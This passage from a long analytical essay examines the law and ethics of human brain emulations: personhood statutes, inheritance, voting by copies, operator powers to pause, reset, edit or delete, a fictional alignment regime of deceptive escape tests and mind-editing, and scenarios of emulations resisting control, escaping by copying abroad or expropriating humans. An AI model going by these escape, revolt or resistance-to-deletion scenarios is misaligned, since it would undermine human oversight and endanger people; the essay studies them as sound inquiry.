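No country has a legal category for emulations, so a court would have to reason from existing rules. The rules on death are fairly clear. In most American states, a person is dead once breathing and circulation, or all functions of the brain, have irreversibly stopped. After a destructive scan, Dave's brain is in slices. DigiDave's lawyer could argue that nothing irreversible has happened because Dave's mind is running again, but the rules concern Dave's organs, which are gone. Dave would be legally dead even if Chalmers's optimistic view of identity is right. If he was alive when the technicians began, prosecutors could charge them with killing him, and his consent would not normally be a defence.

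Dave's house would then go to the people named in his will or, if he left no will, to his relatives. DigiDave could not inherit it, because only a legal person can receive property. Dave might leave money to a human trustee with instructions to pay for DigiDave's hardware. American law allows trusts for pets, as Liebman notes, but a court might refuse to extend that exception to software. A company might work better. It could own the computers and the scan, with Dave's friends as directors, but DigiDave would then depend on them and their successors. After a non-destructive scan there would be nothing to inherit, because BioDave would still be alive and own the house.

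A smaller problem is who would own DigiDave's unfinished book. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that an AI system cannot be an author under American copyright law. If judges applied that ruling to emulations, Dave's heirs would own the chapters he wrote before the scan, and possibly nobody would own the chapters DigiDave wrote afterward.

It is much less clear who would own the scan. The laboratory would own its disks, but owning a disk does not settle who may run what is on it. The closest American precedent may be the case of John Moore, whose doctors turned cells from his spleen into a commercial product. In 1990 California's supreme court held that the doctors should have told him about their financial interest, but that he had no property right in the cells. Copyright probably would not help Dave either, since it protects creative works and a scan is a measurement.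 Most questions would therefore depend on the contract Dave signed, which could let the laboratory sell the scan or start as many copies as it liked. DigiDave would be subject to its terms without being a party to it.

Privacy law has a gap at the same point. The EU's data protection regulation does not apply to the dead, so its protection would lapse just as a destructive scan produced an intimate record of the person's mind. Shravishtha Ajaykumar, in the Observer Research Foundation's *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026), worries that companies could store signals from brain implants now and reconstruct mental states from them once the methods improve. She wants a ban on collecting neural data without consent and on reusing it to profile people. These are sensible protections for the people who supply the data, but they would not protect a mind already rebuilt from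 it.

Ajaykumar also asks who is accountable when identical minds run in several places. At present, only a human or a company could be, since nobody can prosecute a program. If a copy of DigiDave defrauded a customer, the courts would ask whether its operator had ordered the fraud or failed to supervise. That could be unfair to the operator, who might have had no more reason to expect fraud than an ordinary employer has.

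Treating emulations as persons would make the operator's position fairer but would create new puzzles about copies. If DigiDave commits the fraud on Tuesday, a copy that separated from him on Monday is as innocent as an identical twin would be. A copy made on Wednesday remembers the fraud and has the same motives, and both programs descend equally from the one that did it. Punishing both would mean two sentences for one crime, but if neither were punished, emulations could escape punishment by copying themselves. DigiDave might also plan the fraud on Monday, then copy himself and leave the other copy to carry it out. Prosecutors would normally charge the planner with conspiracy, but that requires an agreement between at least two people, and only one person existed when the plan was made.

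### What the American statutes cover

Several American states have already legislated on whether AI can be a person, and some of these statutes describe an emulation quite well. A court would apply their wording, even though the legislators were not thinking of emulations. Liebman reports that Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, warned colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

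A 2022 Idaho law, listed in the state code as *Personhood Status* (Idaho Legislature, 2023), bars granting personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", though existing companies keep their status. The law does not define artificial intelligence, so DigiDave could argue that his intelligence is Dave's natural intelligence running on an artificial machine. He could also argue that he is not asking Idaho to grant him anything, because he is Dave and was already a person. The second argument would probably fail once the court had accepted that Dave was dead. The first might succeed, but the state could still try to exclude him as an inanimate object.

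The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) leaves less room for personhood. No court, legislature or rule-making agency in Utah may grant or "recognize" legal personhood in artificial intelligence, so it would not help to claim that DigiDave has been a person all along. The chapter again leaves artificial intelligence undefined. The ban also covers inanimate objects, land, weather and any member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being, and the chapter defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. An emulation has no body or biological descent, so it is hard to see how it could belong to a species. Since the chapter defines personhood as rights and obligations, a court that placed DigiDave in one of the banned categories could not hold him to a debt either.

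North Dakota's 2023 law is weaker, though commentators often group it with the other two. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* only defines "person" for reading the state's statutes, and the definition includes individuals and organisations but excludes artificial intelligence. A separate entry in the code, under *Other general definitions*, defines an individual as a human being without elaborating. DigiDave would have his best chance in North Dakota, because a judge who thought that having a human mind made him a human being could accept him as a person without contradicting the text. Liebman points out that the original bill would also have denied personhood to corporations, but legislators amended it.

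Tennessee passed the clearest wording in April 2026. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025), "person" in the state's code no longer includes artificial intelligence, an algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine. DigiDave is a software program on any theory of mind, so the exclusion would cover him even if he denied being artificial. The sponsors cited companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and a candidate in Wyoming who tried to run an AI system for office, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

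The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would affect an emulation's daily life more than any other bill. It had three committee hearings in late 2025 and was still in committee the following spring. It defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computational methods. The definition is deliberately broad, and few judges would probably accept an objection from DigiDave that he thinks and does not merely simulate thinking.

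If they did not, Ohio would regard DigiDave as non-sentient for all legal purposes. He could not be married to Dave's widow or serve as a director of the company Dave had set up to protect him. His earnings would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating him, and his owner or user would be liable for any harm he caused. These rules make sense for a chatbot. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that legislators fear companies could otherwise blame their software and avoid paying. But the same rules would come close to slavery if they were applied to a conscious emulation.

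Two other bills show how much depends on wording. Missouri's *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* used a federal definition under which AI pursues "human-defined objectives". Nobody gave DigiDave the goal of finishing the book, so he might fall outside that definition. A court could answer that his objectives are human-defined because he is human, but that would concede his main point. The Missouri bill died when the legislature adjourned, according to the tracking site Ungovr. Oklahoma's House passed a similar measure 94 to 2 in March 2026, and Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no further action after 21 April.

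Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), complains that none of these laws has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing new science. He suggests that they lapse after ten years unless renewed, or that a major scientific assessment trigger a review. Legislatures can always repeal the laws, but they have to find the time and the will to do so, and emulations could not vote for the legislators. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The case was still pending in June 2026.

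### Europe and UNESCO

The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't address personhood, but its definition of an AI system would probably include an emulation. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that affect its surroundings, whether its objectives are explicit or implicit. DigiDave meets these conditions. His lawyer could reply that the definition covers systems that somebody "designed", and that engineers designed the program that runs him but not his mind, which came from Dave. This argument seems weak, since nobody designs a chatbot's opinions either.

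The Act would then regulate him as a product. It requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that human overseers can interrupt them. Sorting job applications is one of the uses it classes as high-risk, so if DigiDave did that work, European law would require his overseers to have a way to stop him, such as a stop button.

UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers tools that measure or alter a nervous system, and the neural data they produce. A brain scan plausibly falls under it, so Dave could cite its principles of consent and mental privacy before the procedure. A running emulation probably falls outside it, because it does not measure or alter anyone's nervous system. The European act, by contrast, covers the program but not the person it came from.

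### Ten thousand new voters

Suppose legislators gave emulations the same rights as everyone else, including the vote. In a town of 10,000 voters, one resident makes 10,000 copies of herself just before an election. She and her copies now have 10,001 of the 20,000 votes, so they would win even if all 9,999 of her neighbours voted the other way. If only half the neighbours voted, about 5,000 copies would be enough. Running 10,000 copies for one hour would cost $400 million at the first section's estimate, which for now rules the plan out.

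Like copying, immigration could double an electorate, but immigrants arrive with their own opinions. If a resident copies herself overnight, the copies share nearly all of her opinions, and she alone decides how many to make. She can in effect decide the election without persuading anybody. A rival with more hardware could make more copies and win the next one.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that minds that can be mass-produced could together have enormous claims to resources and influence. They think ignoring those claims could be a moral catastrophe, but honouring them naively could be disastrous for humanity. Equal votes and unlimited reproduction can coexist among humans because children take about 18 years to become voters and then often disagree with their parents. If minds can be copied instantly, either equal voting or unlimited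 reproduction has to be restricted.

The table shows what four possible rules would do in the town, if nobody else moved in, died or came of age.

| Rule | Votes of the resident and her copies the next day | After 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 10,001 of 20,000 | 10,001 of 20,000 |
| One vote per original, shared | 1 of 10,000 | 1 of 10,000 |
| A vote after 18 years | 1 of 10,000 | 10,001 of 20,000 |
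| No more than one copy each | 2 of 10,001 | 2 of 10,001 |

Giving each copy a vote protects the copies. Each must obey the town's laws and has a separate life to lose, which are the usual reasons for giving an adult a vote. But it wrongs the neighbours, whose votes no longer matter. Liebman mentions a similar danger with AI systems in general, that companies or governments could control billions of new voters.

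Roger Dearnaley's LessWrong essay *3. Uploading* (2023) proposes counting a person and all their copies as one individual. If a destructive scan leaves one emulation, it inherits the original's vote. If there are several copies, or the original survives, they all share that one vote. Dearnaley argues that emulations would have human desires and would resent second-class status, and that people who expected such treatment would refuse to upload or would campaign for rights beforehand, so a society must either forbid uploading or give emulations rights as close to human ones as it can. A shared vote lets society grant those rights without allowing anyone to gain power by copying themselves.

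Dearnaley leaves open how the copies should divide their vote. If 6,000 of the resident's group favour a new road and 4,001 oppose it, fractional voting adds about 0.6 to one side and 0.4 to the other. If the group votes as a unit, the whole vote goes to the road. Either way the rule protects the neighbours completely, but it becomes harder to defend as the copies grow apart. After 30 years a copy may have its own career and marriage, and politics that the resident detests, but still only a ten-thousandth of a vote. An enemy could also exploit the rule by stealing Dave's scan and starting 999 copies, which would cut his vote to a thousandth without his consent.

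A commenter on the essay doubts that fairness requires so much, since no society has ever let every human being vote. That is true, but the usual exclusions, such as age and citizenship, do not obviously apply to the emulation of a lifelong citizen. A more serious flaw in Dearnaley's proposal is that the copies would also share one set of human rights and one "unit of moral worth". If the copies are conscious, this cannot be right, because torturing one would hurt it as much as if it were the only one, and a ten-thousandth of a right not to suffer would give it very little protection. Dividing a vote can be fair, unlike dividing protection from pain, because a vote is a share in a common decision.

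A waiting period would stop a resident from winning an election by copying herself the night before, and it would give copies time to develop their own opinions. But a patient resident could still make her copies now and win in 18 years. The wait also wrongs the copies, who are competent adults from their first day and must obey laws they had no part in choosing. An emulation of Dave made by destructive scanning would lose a vote that Dave had held all his adult life. Legislators would also have to specify whether the wait is measured in calendar time or in time the emulation experiences, since an emulation running at five times human speed would experience 18 years in about three and a half calendar years. Calendar time is what matters for protecting the neighbours, but how far copies diverge depends on how much they have experienced.

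Limits on copying would let every existing emulation have a full vote. They would most directly restrict the freedom of people who want more copies of themselves, perhaps for reasons unrelated to elections, but this is a lighter restriction than taking votes from people who already exist. The limits would be hard to enforce, because copying a program leaves little outward sign and inspectors would need access to private computers. If inspectors found an illegal copy, they could hardly delete it, because it would be a person who had broken no law. The authorities would then have to either give the copy a vote, which would reward whoever made it, or refuse it one, which would punish it for someone else's offence.

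The best arrangement probably combines a limit on copying, as the main safeguard against people gaining votes by copying themselves, with voting rules for copies made in breach of it. Those copies would share the original's vote. If someone else started them without the original's consent, however, the original would keep a whole vote and the copies could wait for votes of their own. All copies would still have full protection against torture and deletion from the first day, since protecting a copy takes no political power from anyone else. These voting rules would not stop copies from acting as a bloc in other ways. They also depend on the authorities knowing how many copies exist, which at first only the operators might know.

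## What controlling an emulation would involve, and whether it could be right

Political control is the power a government has over its citizens through laws, taxes, courts and police, and a government could control emulations in the same way. Operator control is power over the running program, including the power to pause, copy, reset, edit, observe or delete it. No ruler or slaveholder has ever had that kind of power over a human being.

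Either kind of control can exist without the other. Suppose a legislature gave DigiDave, the emulation of Dave, the right to vote. His operator could pause him the night before every election and restart him the day after, so he could never vote. If DigiDave ran himself on his own computers, nobody else would have operator control, but he would still owe taxes and have to obey laws. If he broke the law, the police could seize the computers, and the state would then be his operator.

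Ownership is a legal claim, which an operator may not have. A thief who copied Dave's scan and ran it on rented chips would control the emulation completely without owning it. Employment is an agreement to work for pay, which the worker can end. But DigiDave would be living on the hardware, so if his employer were also his operator, he could leave only if somebody else agreed to run him. At the first section's central estimate of $40,000 per hour of running, that would cost about $350 million a year, so in practice he might have to choose between work and indefinite storage.

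Being the operator's customer would not necessarily protect an emulation. JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021) discusses the Amazon comedy series *Upload*, in which companies move dying people into digital worlds. A company can edit, slow down or delete residents depending on their membership plan and whether they have paid. Human customers can also lose a service if they fall behind on a bill, but they rarely depend on that service to stay alive.

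### What each power secures

| Operator's power | What it secures | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Time to investigate, with no risk that the emulation acts meanwhile | Anaesthesia without consent |
| Resetting | Removal of everything the emulation has learned or decided since the stored state | A drug that causes amnesia |
| Editing | Different goals, beliefs or abilities | Brainwashing or forced psychiatric treatment |
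| Observing | Early warning of what the emulation plans | Secret surveillance, extended to private thoughts |
| Confining | A limit on whom the emulation can reach and what it can damage | Prison or quarantine |
| Deleting | A permanent end to any danger from that copy | Killing |

The comparisons for pausing, resetting and deleting are loose, because how much the emulation loses depends on the length of time. A pause of an hour resembles a nap. After a pause of 30 years, DigiDave would be no older, but most of his friends might be dead. A reset of an hour erases an hour of memories, whereas a reset of ten years erases a decade of friendships, skills and opinions. On Parfit's view of survival, a ten-year reset would do much of what killing him would do.

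How wrong it is to delete a copy also depends on what counts as a separate person. If an operator copies DigiDave and deletes the copy an hour later, Parfit could say that only an hour of experience has been lost, because DigiDave is still running. Anyone who counts each copy as a separate person will say that the operator has killed somebody.

Since nobody yet knows how to find a particular belief in a brain, early operators would probably rely more on pausing, resetting and deleting emulations than on reading or editing their thoughts.

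### The case of Emma

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company, OpenMind, that uses nearly all of these powers on an emulation named Emma. In their story, set in 2080, governments have banned AI systems beyond a certain level after disasters in the 2030s, so OpenMind is trying to reach general intelligence by emulating the brain. It builds Emma from brain scans of thousands of volunteers and sets many of her parameters to the volunteers' average.

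At first Emma is incoherent. Engineers adjust her by trial and error, and after the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. After another million years or so, she becomes coherent.

OpenMind then has to find out whether she is safe. It places her in virtual situations where her wishes conflict with human interests. Often it makes her believe she has escaped into the real world and can copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, the engineers erase her memory, alter her and test her again. Some alterations make her anxious or afraid whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. The engineers also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive, and give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values.

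Emma does much office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday, so OpenMind keeps returning her to such states. After she has experienced about ten million subjective years, in less than two calendar years, customers can hire her for limited tasks. OpenMind then tests groups of copies for ten billion more subjective years before putting her on general sale, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

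These numbers far exceed the first section's estimates. Even at the lowest estimate there, $8,000 for an hour of thought, ten million years would cost about $700 trillion. But Bradley and Saad do not offer the story as a prediction, and most of what OpenMind does to Emma would be wrong even if it happened only once. The scale matters mainly to their claim that the harm would be far greater than any in an ordinary human life.

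### Ten wrongs

The argument assumes that Emma probably has interests like a human adult's, for reasons like those in the second section. Aligning her means giving her goals that agree with human values and checking that she keeps them. In the story, this involves treatment that would gravely wrong a human being, so OpenMind needs a justification, and the obvious ones are weak. But releasing a powerful mind without aligning it could be catastrophic, so the company cannot solve the problem by leaving her alone.

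Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such minds until somebody finds a way out. They do not claim that this is impossible, or even unlikely. They think the argument holds even if we have very little confidence in its first premise. In their view, nobody could reasonably put the chance that Emma has such interests below 1 per cent, and even a 1 per cent risk of such harm is far more than people accept from an airline.

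Two of the ten wrongs on their list concern Emma's existence. OpenMind creates her for its own purposes while foreseeing the harm it will do her, which most parents do not do when they have children. It also destroys a great many versions of her, and it cannot claim self-defence, because the early versions threatened nobody and OpenMind knowingly made the later ones that might pose a threat.

Six more are ways that OpenMind, as the operator, controls Emma: it makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, secretly watches her, confines her and stunts her (holds back abilities she would otherwise develop). Several of these follow from OpenMind's need to know how Emma behaves when she thinks nobody can stop her. The safe way to find out is to make her believe this when it is false.

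The other two are exploitation and disenfranchisement. Emma works without pay and has no real chance to refuse. She cannot vote, own property or make contracts of her own accord, and OpenMind does not let her develop political opinions in case they annoy customers. Even a well-meaning operator could not fix all this alone. As Bradley and Saad note, a welfare officer inside the company might defend Emma's interests there, but could not secure her a say in every country where her copies work.

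They also want OpenMind to show that it commits no further serious wrongs, because a mind with such an unusual history might suffer in ways no human can imagine. Nobody could meet that demand if it were read strictly, since it would require proof about harms that nobody can describe. The concern is still a good reason to look for signs of distress unlike human ones.

The ten wrongs are not equally convincing. Bradley and Saad hold that imprisoning an innocent person is wrong however much freedom he has inside. Yet health authorities quarantine innocent people, and most of us accept this when the danger is real and the period is short. OpenMind has a weaker case than a health authority because it created the danger and hopes to profit from it, but confining an emulation briefly under outside supervision could probably be right. Brainwashing is much harder to excuse, since no emergency power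 that democracies accept lets the state rewrite an innocent person's convictions.

Some obvious improvements would create new problems. If OpenMind stored all versions of Emma instead of deleting them, it would accumulate minds that it had no plan for. If it disabled her pain system, as Sandberg suggests for emulations in research, it might damage her ability to function. It could also train her to want the work. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that wants to dive into the sun and send back data as it dies. They doubt that building it would be permissible for a trivial mission. Even if it is permissible, engineers cannot give Emma such wishes from the start. They would have to train the wishes into her, using the same treatment that the wishes were supposed to excuse.

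### Would anything excuse it?

OpenMind could say that Emma's life is good on balance, perhaps because it gives her years of pleasure after the tests, and that the only realistic alternative may have been never to create her. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for the pleasure, since most shoppers prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that lived well. They also quote Schwitzgebel, who says that someone who punches a colleague cannot justify it by having once supported her pay rise. Making one Emma happy also does not compensate another who suffered and was deleted.

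The reply has some force against the charge of wrongful creation, because it is hard to see a being with a good life as the victim of having been created. But it does not excuse what happens to that being afterwards, just as parents could not justify beating a child by saying they would not have had the child unless they could beat it.

The danger of leaving Emma uncontrolled is a better defence. If she might help to disempower humanity, preventing that could justify a good deal of harm to her. Bradley and Saad answer that people have often excused atrocities against outsiders by citing the benefit to their own group. This history is a reason to suspect the defence, but it does not refute it, because the danger is sometimes real.

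However, the defence covers only what safety requires. It might cover pausing Emma, or confining her while inspectors study her, but not selling her to armies, which makes her more dangerous, or resetting her to the end of her holiday because she does more paperwork that way. It also applies only once she exists. Before then, OpenMind can protect humanity just as well by not building her, although this delays any cures and inventions she would have produced.

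OpenMind's remaining excuse is that if it slowed down to treat Emma well, a less scrupulous company might capture the market, and emulations would be worse off. Bradley and Saad observe that companies that reason this way help create the race, since each gives the others a reason to hurry. They admit that the ethics of such races is difficult, but think the leading company has a special duty not to make one worse.

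The excuse could be sound if a worse rival were close behind and OpenMind would use its lead to protect emulations. But it is less credible from a company that prepares special editions for totalitarian regimes. And if competition is the problem, a company that wants to treat emulations well has good reason to ask for rules that bind its rivals too.

### When the emulation is one identifiable person

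Emma is a composite, so none of the volunteers can claim to be her. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic in much the same way, which makes her a reasonable model for them, but not for a later emulation of one person, such as DigiDave.

Some of the wrongs might be smaller. With a good enough scan, DigiDave would be coherent from the start, without millions of years of confusion, and Dave's friends could tell the laboratory a lot about his character. But if the scan were poor, every failed attempt would be a damaged version of a particular man.

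Other wrongs would be greater for DigiDave. Emma has no convictions before OpenMind starts shaping her, so the company could compare its work to bringing up a child, though the comparison is not very persuasive. DigiDave has Dave's convictions from the start, and editing him would take them away. Deceiving him might require faking his wife. Confinement would separate him from a home he remembers and from people who might want him back. Nobody outside OpenMind is looking for Emma, but those people could hire a lawyer or talk to a newspaper about DigiDave.

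DigiDave's case also raises a question that Emma's does not, because Dave might have agreed to everything beforehand.

### Consent before the scan

Suppose Dave signs a contract agreeing that his emulation will work for the laboratory for five years without pay, and that the laboratory may reset the emulation whenever it likes. The emulation, DigiDave, wakes up and remembers signing, but wants to go home.

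If DigiDave is not Dave, the contract cannot bind him, because nobody can sign away another competent adult's labour. The unfairness is clearest after a non-destructive scan, when BioDave, who signed the contract, keeps the fee and DigiDave does the work. If DigiDave is Dave, he made a promise that he now wants to break, and promises can bind people who regret them.

For example, a soldier who enlists and changes his mind after basic training usually cannot just leave, and he may go to prison if he deserts. Democracies accept this because the term is limited, the purpose is public, and the soldier keeps his pay, his vote and his right to a lawyer. The American armed forces also discharge some people who sincerely become conscientious objectors after joining.

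Dave's contract resembles enlistment in little except its limited term, and resetting could make even the term meaningless. If the laboratory reset DigiDave every Sunday to his state on the previous Monday, he would never remember more than a week of service and could not tell when his five years were over. The laboratory could also start a thousand copies and claim five years from each under the same contract.

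An advance medical directive records what treatment a patient wants or refuses if she later becomes unable to decide. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the directive should prevail even over the apparent wishes of a contented patient with dementia, because it expresses the values by which she lived. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should protect the patient as she is now. Neither argument helps the laboratory, because a competent patient can revoke her directive at any time, and DigiDave is as competent as Dave was if the emulation is accurate.

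Directives would be more useful when an emulation goes wrong. Dave could instruct the laboratory to pause any emulation that woke in pain or confusion and could not say what it wanted, and he would be a better judge of that than the laboratory.

Some psychiatric patients go further and ask doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. The usual justification is that they will recover and be glad they were treated. A laboratory might similarly predict that DigiDave will come to approve of how it treated him. But if he approves because engineers have edited him, his approval is no evidence that the treatment was right. Bradley and Saad raise a similar difficulty about Emma, who cannot consent in advance to the process that produces her consent.

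The closest comparison is a contract to become a slave. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that such a contract should be void, because we respect a person's choices for the sake of his freedom, and this choice gives that freedom up. But Robert Nozick held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery.

American law is consistent with Mill's view. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as a punishment for crime, and in 1911 the Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law that in effect punished workers who took an advance on their wages and then quit. A court can make someone who breaks an employment contract pay damages, but will not order him back to work. These rules would protect DigiDave only if the court accepted him as a person. Even on Nozick's view, Dave may enslave only himself, so that view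 supports the contract only if DigiDave is Dave. That claim is especially hard to defend if there are a thousand DigiDaves.

Dave's consent can therefore justify scanning him, and perhaps starting one emulation. It cannot replace asking the emulation, DigiDave, once he is awake, and asking is fair only if he can refuse without the laboratory deleting him. A laboratory that starts DigiDave should set aside money to support him if he refuses, just as parents have to support a child who doesn't want to join the family business.

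### "Lena"

The short story "Lena" (2021), by the British writer Sam Hughes, who publishes as qntm, describes a world without these safeguards. It takes the form of an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, an image made in 2031 of a human brain, and the first that could run on a computer. Courts have ruled that Acevedo, the person whose brain was scanned, has no right to restrict the image's use, so other people run copies as they please.

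A new copy is cooperative at first. Operators give him a false date because he works better if he thinks little time has passed, and they avoid telling him that his original is dead because the news makes him withdraw. They give him work, some of it menial, until he tires and eventually rebels. Acevedo himself came to regard the upload as the worst mistake of his life and wanted every copy deleted.

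The copy's early cooperation is not informed consent, because he cooperates out of mistaken beliefs about what year it is and what has happened to the people he knew. If the copies are persons, Acevedo's regret does not give him the right to have them deleted, any more than he has the right to hire them out. He could fairly demand that nobody start another copy.

In a forum thread that stickynotememo posted as *Lena by qntm (2021)*, one commenter reads the story as a parable about slavery and labour rights. Even badly treated warehouse workers, the commenter writes, can walk out, protest or smash the equipment. The commenter also finds it odd that the operators have to win each copy's cooperation, when they could do it once and store the result. Real operators probably would, and every later copy would then wake up already persuaded without ever having been asked.

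Another commenter quotes a later essay in which Hughes describes the story's ideal business as one that deals with its workers only through a software interface and no longer sees them as human. Customers who bought an hour's work through such an interface might never learn that a person had done it, so a law protecting emulations would depend on inspectors with access to the machines behind the interface.

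## Whether emulations would resist human political control

Resistance to a government can be mild or violent. DigiDave might write to a newspaper about a law he disliked, or vote against it if he had a vote. He might go on strike, or emigrate by sending a copy of himself to computers in another country. He might sabotage his work equipment, and a large group of emulations might try to seize power. Arguing and voting are ways of taking part in democratic control, so they don't weaken it, but sabotage and seizing power are attempts to end it.

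Early emulations would find it difficult even to strike or emigrate. A strike works only if the employer cannot easily replace the strikers, and DigiDave's operator could restart him from a state stored before he stopped work. To emigrate, he would have to send at least three petabytes of data to a country with 10,000 or more spare chips. Sending three petabytes takes about four weeks at 10 gigabits per second, and it would create a copy abroad while the original DigiDave stayed at home.

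### Motives, numbers and speed

The argument that emulations would resist human control assumes that a faithful emulation keeps a human being's motives, that human beings resent subjection, and that emulations would be fast and numerous enough to act on their resentment.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but only for faithful emulations. An emulation with faulty rules might be unusually placid or angry, and a company that shaped an emulation the way OpenMind shapes Emma might train the resentment out of it. A faithful emulation would also keep motives that favour obedience. DigiDave remembers growing up among humans, still has Dave's friends, and may well regard humans as his own people.

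The second premise is too broad. Most people put up with being governed, paying taxes they think too high and obeying laws they voted against. They are much more likely to resent having no say, or having fewer rights than their neighbours. If DigiDave kept Dave's vote and house, he would have about as much reason to revolt as Dave had. Under the Ohio bill, which would take away his earnings, he would have far more reason to. The premise therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that emulations would resist being subjects without rights. They might accept a mostly human electorate that included them.

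Running at high speed would give emulations more means and more motive to resist human control. Suppose a legislature postpones a bill against deleting emulations by 30 days. An emulation running at five times human speed would experience the delay as 150 days, and one running at a thousand times human speed would experience it as about 82 years. In 82 years, the faster emulation could train as a lawyer and then as a programmer, and plan a revolt. It would also spend that time not knowing whether its operator was about to delete it.

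Current estimates support only the lower speed, the ceiling given in the first section. *If Uploads Come First* (1994), by the economist Robin Hanson, reached about 260 times human speed by assuming computers made of nanoscale mechanical parts, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) takes roughly a thousand times as typical. Nobody has built hardware that could run a human emulation at either speed. Even at five times human speed, renting the chips to run a single emulation for 30 days would cost about $29 million, so the first emulations would also be few.

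Speed would also help an emulation less than the 82 years suggest. A fast emulation might break into a computer in seconds, but voters would still take days to read its letters, and trucks, power stations and chip factories would work at their usual pace. The operator sets the emulation's speed and could pause it until the legislature met again.

### Hanson's account of an emulation economy

Hanson expects emulations to have human motives, run very fast and eventually become very numerous, yet he thinks they could live at peace with biological humans. In his 1994 essay, he imagines an emulation who earns a good wage as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers her a loan to buy the hardware for a copy of herself. She might accept, repeatedly, if each copy could repay its loan and still have a life worth living. Copies need no schooling, so they start work almost at once, and wages fall to the lowest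 level that any capable emulation will accept. By then, a large fraction of contract lawyers are copies of that emulation.

Billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job. Biological humans could no longer live on wages, but they would own land, shares and the firms that lend to emulations, all of which would gain value as the economy grew. Hanson describes their descendants as "rich but marginalized". People who owned nothing except their ability to work would be much worse off. He would rather tax emulations to compensate these people than ban emulation, since a ban in one country would only delay the change and might make it more sudden.

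Peace in this society would depend partly on shared property law. Hanson compares a revolt by emulations to short people killing all the tall people. Short people could perhaps do it, but some of their best friends are tall, and another group, such as blond people, might be attacked next. Emulations who borrowed, traded and held property under the same law as humans would have a similar reason not to overturn that law.

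It would also depend on agreement in advance. An emulation would accept the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed, including, as Hanson says in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that this life ends when the copy can no longer pay for it. The copy would remember agreeing moments earlier, so the terms would not surprise it, but it might feel differently years later, when the money ran out. Hanson's answer is that selection would favor emulations who valued life even when it was hard and who thought of deletion as something like forgetting a drunken party, since they would make more copies than others. Lenders would look for such emulations from the start because they would be the most likely to repay.

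Hanson describes conditions for peace between humans and emulations, but does not predict that emulations will obey. In 1994 he called revolt "rare in practice", though he added that violence is more common between separated groups and that slaves have rebelled. He advised against banishing emulations to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that his colleague Bryan Caplan quotes in a review for Econlib (2016), Hanson calls a comfortable retirement for humans "a reasonable hope". He writes that "ems may be reluctant to expropriate or exterminate ordinary humans" if both groups rely on closely connected legal, financial and political systems and keep many direct social ties.

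### Whether those conditions would last

Social ties between emulations and humans would weaken if emulations ran very fast. If a human took a minute to answer a friend's question, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would wait nearly 17 hours for the answer. At five times human speed, the wait would be five minutes, and the two could still remain friends.

The shared legal system is probably a stronger protection, but rulers have sometimes confiscated one group's property without endangering everyone else's. Between 1536 and 1541 Henry VIII dissolved the English monasteries and took their land, a large share of the country's total, and English property law survived. The line between emulations and biological humans would be clearer than the line between short and tall people, so emulations would have less reason to fear that confiscation would spread.

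Humans in Hanson's economy would also have little to offer in exchange for being left alone. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post, it seems at first glance that powerful creatures would take a human's property if it was worth more to them, less the cost of stealing it, than anything the human might produce with it. Humans who had stopped working would produce very little, so their safety would depend on theft being costly. The post nevertheless expresses somewhat more hope than before that law could protect people from AI systems much more capable than they are.

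Caplan thinks the speed of emulations makes the danger acute. If each generation of emulations has only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, but many generations pass in one human year, he puts the risk at around 40 per cent a year. That figure requires about 100 generations a year. The table applies his 0.5 per cent to other speeds, assuming a generation lasts 25 subjective years.

| Speed | Generations per calendar year | Chance of expropriation per calendar year |
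|---|---|---|
| 5 times human speed | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 260 times | about 10 | 5% |
| 1,000 times | 40 | 18% |
| 2,500 times | 100 | 39% |

At the speed that current estimates support, the risk would build up slowly, to about 10 per cent over a century. Caplan's method also treats the risk in each generation as independent of what happened in earlier ones. If emulations kept the peace for ten generations because their courts and banks depended on it, the eleventh would probably be safer than the first. And if a revolt required new factories or weapons, the time needed to build them would be measured in calendar years, not generations of emulations. The calculation shows why a fast society should not be judged by human calendars, but nobody has any evidence for the 0.5 per cent figure.

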